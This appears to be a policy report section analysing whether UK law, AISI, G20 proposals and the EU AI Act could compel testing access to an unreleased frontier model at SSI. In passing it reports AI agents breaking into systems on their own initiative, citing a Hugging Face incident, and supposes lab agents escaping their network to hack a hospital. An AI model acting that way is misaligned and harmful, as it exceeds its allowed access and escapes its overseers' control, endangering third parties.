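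Access did improve. AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025 (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)), and a minister told the Lords in June 2026 that it was one of a handful of organizations to see Mythos and Fable before release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). But Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, told Narayan in July that AISI had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time to test them, and that it could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail.

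### What British law could reach

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is probably the first law a British official would look at. It lets ministers review deals in which someone gains control of a company or asset, and then block them or attach conditions to protect national security. They can order people to provide information or give evidence for a review. Anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse risks up to two years in prison, or fines of up to £30,000 plus £15,000 a day.

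These powers come with conditions that SSI doesn't currently meet:

- There has to be a deal, such as a purchase that takes the buyer above 25% of a company's shares or gives it material influence over the company's policy.
- The company or asset has to have a British link. A foreign company counts only if it carries on activities in the United Kingdom or supplies goods or services to people there.
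- Ministers must need the information for their work under the Act, which does not include general safety testing.
- Ministers can send a notice abroad only to people with certain ties to Britain, such as British nationals, companies that do business there, and buyers of British companies.

Nvidia's investment in SSI fails the second condition, so ministers could not use the Act to ask either company about it. If SSI bought a London startup, ministers could review the purchase for 30 working days and then for another 45. They could ask who owns SSI and how it would protect the startup's research. But any condition they put on the purchase would have to address a risk from the purchase, and a test of the model in Palo Alto would have little to do with that risk.

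The Act can cover licenses as well as purchases. In 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. SSI could therefore come under the Act by licensing a British university's research. It could avoid this by hiring the researchers instead, since hiring isn't an acquisition.

Other British laws depend on having users or victims in the country.

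| What would have to happen | Law | What officials could get |
|---|---|---|
| SSI buys a British company or licenses British research | National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Information about the deal, and conditions on it |
| SSI runs an online service of a type the Act regulates, with British users | Online Safety Act 2023 | Information, and a live view of tests on the service |
| SSI offers a service to people in Britain or monitors their behavior | Data protection law | Information about personal data |
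| Someone uses SSI's model to break into a British computer | Computer Misuse Act 1990 | A criminal investigation, with American help |

The most useful precedent is Ofcom's power in the second row. The communications regulator can require a company to let it watch remotely while the company demonstrates or tests its systems. None of the American powers described earlier covers watching a test so clearly. Parliament could give AISI a similar power, but Ofcom's covers only services with links to Britain.

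The crime in the last row requires a person who knowingly sets out to get unauthorized access. If an agent broke into a British hospital on its own initiative, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, prosecutors might have nobody to charge.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers a new power over AI. According to the law firm Wiggin, it amends the Online Safety Act so that ministers can make regulations to reduce harms to individuals. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, Rough (2026) describes the target as mainly illegal AI-generated content and reports that ministers had not used the power by October. A model that produces nothing for anyone in Britain seems a poor first case for it.

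### The American request to go first

AISI's reliance on goodwill caused trouble in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until after a US review. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies."

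The request came soon after AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Access had also been interrupted before. In July Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons committee, said the United States had delayed Britain's access to particular advanced models in recent weeks.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, repeats the Telegraph's account that Narayan had lobbied privately for the change.

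Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the gap at 17 days, the time between Politico's first report on 24 September and the Telegraph's. The real gap may have been longer. Butcher writes that the White House's order prompted Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos 5.1, while Kelly treated the 24 September news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. If Butcher is right about the cause, the Americans had probably made their request some time before anyone reported it.

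AISI can tolerate testing a product after the Americans, because it may still get its turn before the launch. But if no launch is planned, "after the American review" could mean any time. A 17-day wait is also longer than the 14-day pause before internal use proposed earlier, so British testers would arrive when SSI's staff were already using the model.

### The promised AI bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, and the government made a similar commitment in the King's Speech that July. According to Rough, the government had introduced no such legislation by October 2026.

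The clearest description of the bill dates from November 2024, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would make the existing voluntary agreements with AI companies legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. Those changes would not affect SSI, which has no voluntary agreement.

Pressure for a law has grown since. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for legislation and a new body to oversee the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Narayan (2026) answered the business committee's questions that month and promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which does not commit the government to any of them. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.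 Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British bill.

Whether a bill would cover an unreleased model depends on choices that ministers haven't made. They have said they prefer to regulate almost all AI "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*). SSI's models aren't used in Britain, so a law based on that principle wouldn't cover them. The business committee's list of ten gaps in British law comes closer to covering such models, because it includes both the lack of statutory powers over model access and weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment. An official reading a future bill should check that it addresses both, because a power to see models "before release" would miss models that are never released, as the American bills would.

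Even a perfectly worded trigger would be hard to enforce against a lab abroad. Parliament can in theory legislate for anyone anywhere. It could, as the constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings observed, ban smoking in the streets of Paris, but it would depend on the French to enforce the ban. The business committee concedes that firms headquartered in the United States and China, which make most of the strongest models, are beyond British jurisdiction.

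A British law could influence SSI before it releases anything by closing the British market to any developer that had refused AISI access during training. SSI says it will eventually have one product, and might want to sell it there. But the founders would have to accept a substantial burden now to keep access to a medium-sized market at an unknown date, and a lab that had built superintelligence could renegotiate from a very strong position. Rules for British data centers would have less effect. Narayan told MPs that about three-quarters of the world's capacity is in the United States and that Britain has very little.

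The government does intend to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centers within British cybersecurity rules and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. If SSI kept a copy of its weights in a British data center, British officials might learn that someone had tried to steal them, but the bill would not give them the right to test the model.

### The Manchester Compact

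On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI might be approaching a point where it could improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree to a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
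- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. On the day of Burnham's appearance, it published a letter warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nothing reliably shows they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

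None of the four guardrails depends on release. Burnham's main fear is AI that builds better AI, which would happen inside a lab, and SSI's plan fits that description at least as well as OpenAI's. In that respect the compact suits an unreleased model better than anything the British government has proposed before. The third guardrail is the one that matters for access, but its "independent experts" could easily turn out to be auditors whom the company picks and pays, as under the White House accord of September.

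The compact could also be no stronger than its least willing members allow, because the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. The United States is the member whose agreement would matter most for SSI, and President Trump prefers that American developers largely police themselves. Israel is not a member. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind before his announcement and planned to call OpenAI's, but his office did not mention SSI.

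### Joint testing alongside CAISI

Britain's current route to access is to join an American test. The two governments signed a joint testing agreement in April 2024, and their institutes tested Anthropic and OpenAI models together later that year. For SSI, CAISI would agree terms with the lab and include a few AISI staff on the testing team.

CAISI would itself benefit from a joint test. The five-week test described earlier would take 20 person-weeks from its very small staff, but only ten if AISI supplied two of the four testers. AISI could also bring its simulated networks and its recent experience with Mythos Preview and its successors. SSI would face one test instead of two, which would address the old complaint that every country wants its own. But SSI would be letting a second government see its model, and anything the AISI staff took home would come under a second freedom-of-information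 law.

Everything here depends on American consent. CAISI has no known agreement with SSI, so there is no known test for AISI to join. Even if there were one, the White House could keep AISI out with another request, and CAISI's staff now reportedly answer informally to a White House office. Disputes over other subjects can also interfere. A September 2025 technology agreement included cooperation between the two institutes, but Washington reportedly suspended it three months later over a trade dispute.

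AISI should ask in writing to be included in any agreement between CAISI and SSI before they sign it. The terms should let British testers start on the same day as the Americans and specify which results they may take back to the UK. Adding the UK later would mean reopening the agreement with a lab that was reluctant to sign it.

Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and Israel could accept. AISI's testers could then in principle examine a model in Tel Aviv without CAISI. Washington would probably see that as a way around its own review. After what happened in September, a British government that wants to keep its access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is unlikely to risk it to examine SSI's.

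## What the EU AI Act can require of a developer with nothing on the EU market

Britain has skilled testers but no law that gives them access to a model, whereas the European Union has such a law. Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act for general-purpose models, has been able to demand a model's weights and the same access that the developer's own staff have. It can demand these only from a "provider", and a company normally becomes the provider of a model by putting it on the European market. SSI has no known staff, customers or partners in the Union, so on the public facts the Act does not apply to it. Giving even one company in the EU an account would almost certainly bring SSI under the Act, and opening an office there might.

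### The definitions that matter

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. According to *Recital 97*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that come before a European law's binding articles.

Under Article 2, the Act's rules for models apply only to companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", wherever they are based. The rules for systems also apply to anyone who puts a system into service in the Union, uses one there, or runs one abroad whose output is used in the Union. A lab that keeps its model to itself is therefore more likely to come under the rules for systems. This is a problem for the AI Office, because its strongest powers are in the rules for models.

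The other key terms are in Article 3. The table follows the wording in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law.

| Term | Meaning | Effect on a lab that sells nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Someone who develops a model or system and places it on the market, or puts a system into service under their own name | Training a model is not enough |
| Placing on the market | First making a model or system available on the Union market | A single customer could be enough |
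| Making available | Supplying it to the Union market, paid or free, "in the course of a commercial activity" | A free trial can count |
| Putting into service | Supplying a system to someone for first use, or "for own use in the Union" | Covers internal use, but only of systems |
| Deployer | Anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal purposes | Could include the lab itself |
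| General-purpose AI model | A model that can do a wide range of tasks well, except one used for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market | An unreleased model may not count at all |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the terms in the table, the scope of the rules for models or the AI Office's powers over models, so older commentaries are still useful on these points. It also added powers over systems, which would matter if SSI opened a European office.

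### What the provider of a large model has to do

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American cutoff. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, 32,000 chips would reach the EU threshold in nine days for about $14 million.

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk without being notified, and it publishes a list of such models, subject to trade secrecy. A lab that wants to keep a strong model secret from rivals might object more to being listed than to the duties.

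Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including by attacking it, and to report serious incidents. The provider must also protect the model and the computers that hold it against attackers, and reduce risks from the model's development as well as its use.

### What the AI Office can demand

These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Companies with models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. SSI had none, so it would get no extra time.

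Article 91 lets the Commission request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can set a deadline and a minimum speed for the connection. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the testers did. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

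On paper, this is better than any access CAISI or AISI is publicly known to have negotiated. Turning off the logs helps testers because the lab can't see which questions to prepare for. But a lab that worries about theft would lose its best record of what the outsiders copied, and SSI would object strongly. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the testing. It has to consider any contracts the experts have had with AI companies in the previous 12 months, and the provider can object to the experts in writing.

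Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that refuses access or gives false answers up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. SSI sells nothing, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, about 0.2% of the money it has raised. American courts generally don't enforce fines imposed by foreign governments, so the Commission might have trouble collecting it. The Commission can also order a model off the European market, but that wouldn't affect a company with no model there.

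### Why a model's life cycle starts before anyone is a provider

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run. Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Its signatories agree to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and to continue developing a model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

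The duties fall on a provider, meaning someone who develops a model and "places it on the market". That may exclude a lab like SSI, even though all this otherwise seems to describe it from the first day of training.

Suppose the lab starts its four-month training run on 1 January. At a steady pace, the run passes 10^25 operations around 6 January. If the lab plans to give European partners access in August, it should probably notify the Commission the previous autumn, within two weeks of deciding how large the run will be. If it plans no European release, then on the ordinary reading it has no obligations to the Commission in January, because the model does not yet have a provider even though its life cycle has begun.

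The two ideas are fairly consistent if placing a model on the market brings a company under the Act and the life cycle then determines how far back the company's duties go. The remaining question is whether a company can place a model on the market without letting any outsider use it.

### Whether internal use can count as placing on the market

On a narrow reading, the EU AI Act can't require anything of a developer with nothing on the EU market. Article 2 mentions putting systems into service but not putting models into service, and lawmakers could easily have added models if they had wanted to cover a company's own use of them. Article 3 excludes models used for research before they reach the market. Recital 97 says the duties for models should apply "once" the models are on the market.

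The legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, updated 2026) examines the broad reading in detail. Pistillo, who also co-wrote Apollo's report on internal use, considers two arguments for it.

One argument is that "commercial activity" could include a company's use of a model in its own business. The Commission's general guide to product rules refers to a "business related context", and the EU's deforestation regulation expressly counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of "placing on the market". The reading would also leave little difference between that phrase and "putting into service".

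Pistillo finds the other argument more persuasive. A lab that wants its model to do useful work has to connect it to tools, code and computers, and the result is an AI system. If staff in the Union can use the system, the lab has put it into service for its own use there. Under recital 97, a model that its provider builds into such a system "should be considered to be placed on the market". The lab is then a provider of both the model and the system. If training the model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the lab has all the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

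Under the recital's next sentence, however, the duties for models should "in any case" not apply to a company's own model used in purely internal processes, as long as these are "not essential for providing a product or a service to third parties" and don't affect people's rights. That seems to defeat the argument for most internal use. But the recital then adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

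SSI's lawyers would answer that no obligation is "relevant" until a model is on the market. The Commission could reply that because "always" comes straight after an exception for internal use, the exception must not cover the most dangerous models. The Commission's reading is more natural, but Article 2 still requires a model to be placed on the market. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has repeatedly held that a recital can't override a law's articles, as Pistillo notes in discussing a different recital.

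Pistillo argues that the narrow reading could also lead the Act to cover a company's less capable internal systems while leaving out those built on its most capable models. A simple tool for sorting job applications might then face more scrutiny than a model that can break into networks.

The Commission seems to lean toward a fairly broad reading of "placing on the market". Its guidelines include a model used for "internal processes" as an example. Given the recital, this probably means processes that a product or service for others depends on. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025).

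### The research exclusions

SSI could also argue that it only does research. Article 2 has two exclusions for research, and neither fits the company well.

Article 2(6) excludes from the Act models and systems that a lab has built and deployed "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers once the resulting system is in use. SSI's founding statement promises "one goal and one product", which could make it hard for SSI to show that research is its sole purpose.

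The Act doesn't define scientific or product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law. That law treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. It treats improving a production process as product-oriented. By analogy, deliberately training a small model to misbehave to study it would be scientific, while using a model to make the next model's training more efficient would be product-oriented. SSI's staff would probably use a model largely for the second purpose.

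Pistillo acknowledges weaknesses in the analogy. Some plainly scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous, and EU data protection law covers a broad range of scientific research, including privately funded work. A lab looking for an entirely new way to build AI would have a better claim to the exclusion than one refining a chatbot, but it would have to show that it built the model solely for research.

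Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. The exclusion covers the hypothetical lab while it trains and tests its model from January to April, but not a system that staff in the Union start using in May. It also expressly doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

### Everything stays outside the Union

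If SSI trains, stores and uses its model only in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, which matches what is publicly known, the Act does not apply. Article 2 covers models placed on the market "in the Union", and its rules for systems apply only if a system, a user or an output is there. Training a model with more than 10^25 operations adds duties only for a company that is already a provider.

This probably holds even if the model does damage in Europe. If SSI's agents escaped its network and hacked a hospital in Lyon, the company could argue that nobody in the Union had "used" the model's output. French prosecutors could investigate, but the Act would give the AI Office a weak basis for intervening.

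The AI Office could still write to SSI and ask for a test, as any institute can. It couldn't fine the company for ignoring the request, because Articles 91 and 92 let it make demands only of a model's provider. A public alert from the scientific panel might embarrass SSI, but it wouldn't oblige the company to do anything.

### Staff in Paris use the model

If SSI opened a Paris office and ten researchers there used a coding agent running on computers in California, the Act would very probably apply to the agent as a system. SSI would have supplied it "for own use in the Union", and would also be a deployer with staff there. Whether the Act's rules for models would apply depends on recital 97.

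The exception for internal processes suits SSI better than it suits any large developer. When OpenAI's engineers use an internal model to improve ChatGPT, the Commission can argue that the model is essential to a product. SSI has no product, so the Commission's case against it would rest almost entirely on the word "always" and on showing that the model passed 10^25 operations. That argument is reasonable but might fail, and SSI could challenge it in the Court of Justice.

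If the Commission won, the AI Office could demand everything described above, including the weights held in California. The White House would probably object, as it did to British testers seeing American models first.

If the Commission lost, the AI Office would still have its new powers over AI systems. Since July it has been the only supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can order access to a system and an explanation of how it works, enter business premises in the Union, copy records and question staff. It might need a French judge's permission to enter the company's office in France, and it couldn't enter the one in Palo Alto.

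But the office can use these powers only to enforce the rules for systems, and few of those apply to a coding agent. SSI would have to support its staff's understanding of AI and avoid banned practices such as generating intimate images of real people without consent. Inspectors could hardly use those rules to justify a month of hacking tests.

The fines are even weaker. Breaking most rules for AI systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of revenue, but for a small or medium-sized company the limit is whichever is lower. Unless one investor owns a large share of it, SSI would probably qualify, since it has about 50 employees and no sales, and its maximum fine would then be zero. The AI Office can also charge daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income. If SSI earned $40 million a year in interest, as assumed for the FRONTIER Act, that would be about $5,500 a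 day.

### A service for European customers runs on the model

The hypothetical lab might sell a translation service that runs on its model without ever releasing the model itself. Law firms in the EU could upload contracts and get translations back without being told which model produced them.

The Act applies to the model as well as the translation service, because the lab has built its own model into a system on the Union market, and recital 97 treats such a model as placed on the market too. The exception for internal processes doesn't apply, because the model is essential to a service for third parties. The AI Office could require notice, documents, safety tests and incident reports, and under Article 92 it could demand direct access to the hidden model instead of testing only the translation service.

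The answer is less certain if customers never use a system themselves. Suppose the lab's staff use the model to find security flaws and then send European clients a written report. The Commission could cite its "internal processes" example. The lab could reply that recital 97 lists cases where the duties don't apply, which doesn't mean they apply in every other case. The Commission probably has the stronger argument, since the recital's condition about third parties would otherwise have very little effect.

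A similar question arises at the large labs, which may keep their strongest model internal and use it to generate training data for a smaller one that they sell in Europe. The Commission could call the stronger model essential to the product, but it would be safer to rely on the rules for the smaller model. Under the Act's recitals, the computation used to generate training data counts toward the smaller model's total, and the provider has to document how it trained that model. The AI Office could therefore ask about the stronger model without first proving that it is on the market.

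### The lab sells a drug design

A lab in California could use its model to design a drug molecule and sell the design to a German company, which makes the drug in Leverkusen. Neither the model nor any AI system enters the EU.

The Act probably applies to the lab's system, because Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign companies where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The recitals limit this to output that the company intended for use there. If the lab had sold the design to an American firm that took it to Germany on its own initiative, the lab would have a good defense.

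The paragraph about output doesn't mention models, so to use Articles 91 and 92, the AI Office would have to argue that the model was essential to providing a product, the design. This is the weakest of the arguments for treating an internal model as placed on the market, because the definition requires someone to supply the model itself for distribution or use on the Union market, and the German company bought a molecule.

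The research exclusion in Article 2(6) covers both an excluded model and its output. A lab that built a model only to study proteins might fall outside the Act altogether, though selling the results would weaken its claim to a purely scientific purpose. The exclusion would be much harder to claim for a lab that used its general-purpose model for the same work.

The AI Office could order access to the system and an explanation of it, but it would have almost no rules to enforce. Drug discovery isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the lab has no premises in the EU to inspect.

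### One European partner gets an account

If SSI gave one carmaker in Munich a free account for a month, the Act would almost certainly apply in full, because the account would be the "first making available" of the model on the Union market. The definition covers free supply, and a trial by a possible customer is a commercial activity on any ordinary view. The Act does not require a public launch or a minimum number of users.

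SSI would have to notify the Commission within two weeks if the model took more than 10^25 operations to train. Article 54 would also have required SSI, as a foreign provider, to appoint a representative in the Union before opening the account. The AI Office could then demand documents, test the model with employee-level access and order SSI to reduce any serious risk it found.

A university would be a less clear case than a carmaker. If researchers in Delft were helping SSI check the model before any commercial use, SSI could argue that this was still development, but not if the researchers were trying the model out on real work. An investor with an account looks much closer to the carmaker's case.

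This makes the August rumors relevant to the EU. If an investor tried an SSI model through their own account while working in the Union, SSI may already be a provider without having told anyone. When officials ask who outside the company has used its models, they should also ask where those people were at the time.

### What a later release would reveal about earlier training

Suppose SSI spends three more years building models in private and then offers one to European customers. Article 53 would require it to document how it trained and tested the model, including the test results. The Act's annexes list further details to include, such as the model's design, the computation used and the training time. SSI would have to give these documents to the AI Office on request and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Its representative in the Union would keep the documents available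 for ten years after release.

The code of practice goes further for companies that follow it. Under Measure 7.1, a company reports how it has used the model so far, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Under Measure 7.3, it reports how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. From a lab like SSI, the AI Office would get an account of internal use that nobody outside the lab had seen. A company that doesn't follow the code must show another adequate way of meeting its duties.

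These duties cover the history of the released model, not everything the lab has done. If SSI had built and discarded four earlier models, it would not have to document each one. But if one of them had generated training data for the released model, SSI would probably have to describe it, since that is part of how SSI trained the released model.

The AI Office would have difficulty fining SSI for tests SSI didn't run while it had nothing on the market. On the narrow reading, SSI wasn't yet a provider, and on the broad reading a fine would depend on SSI having staff or services in the Union. But the office could treat the missing tests as a gap in SSI's current risk assessment and require SSI to run them before selling more widely. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the office can keep a model off the market on initial evidence of a breach.

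The Act restricts what the AI Office can do with confidential information, so the Office couldn't simply pass SSI's documents to CAISI or AISI. SSI could share them itself if it had kept them. Records of training computation are easy to save, but test results for early checkpoints are hard to reconstruct once the lab has deleted the checkpoints. Even a lab with no plans for Europe would lose little by keeping both the records and the test results from its first training run onward.
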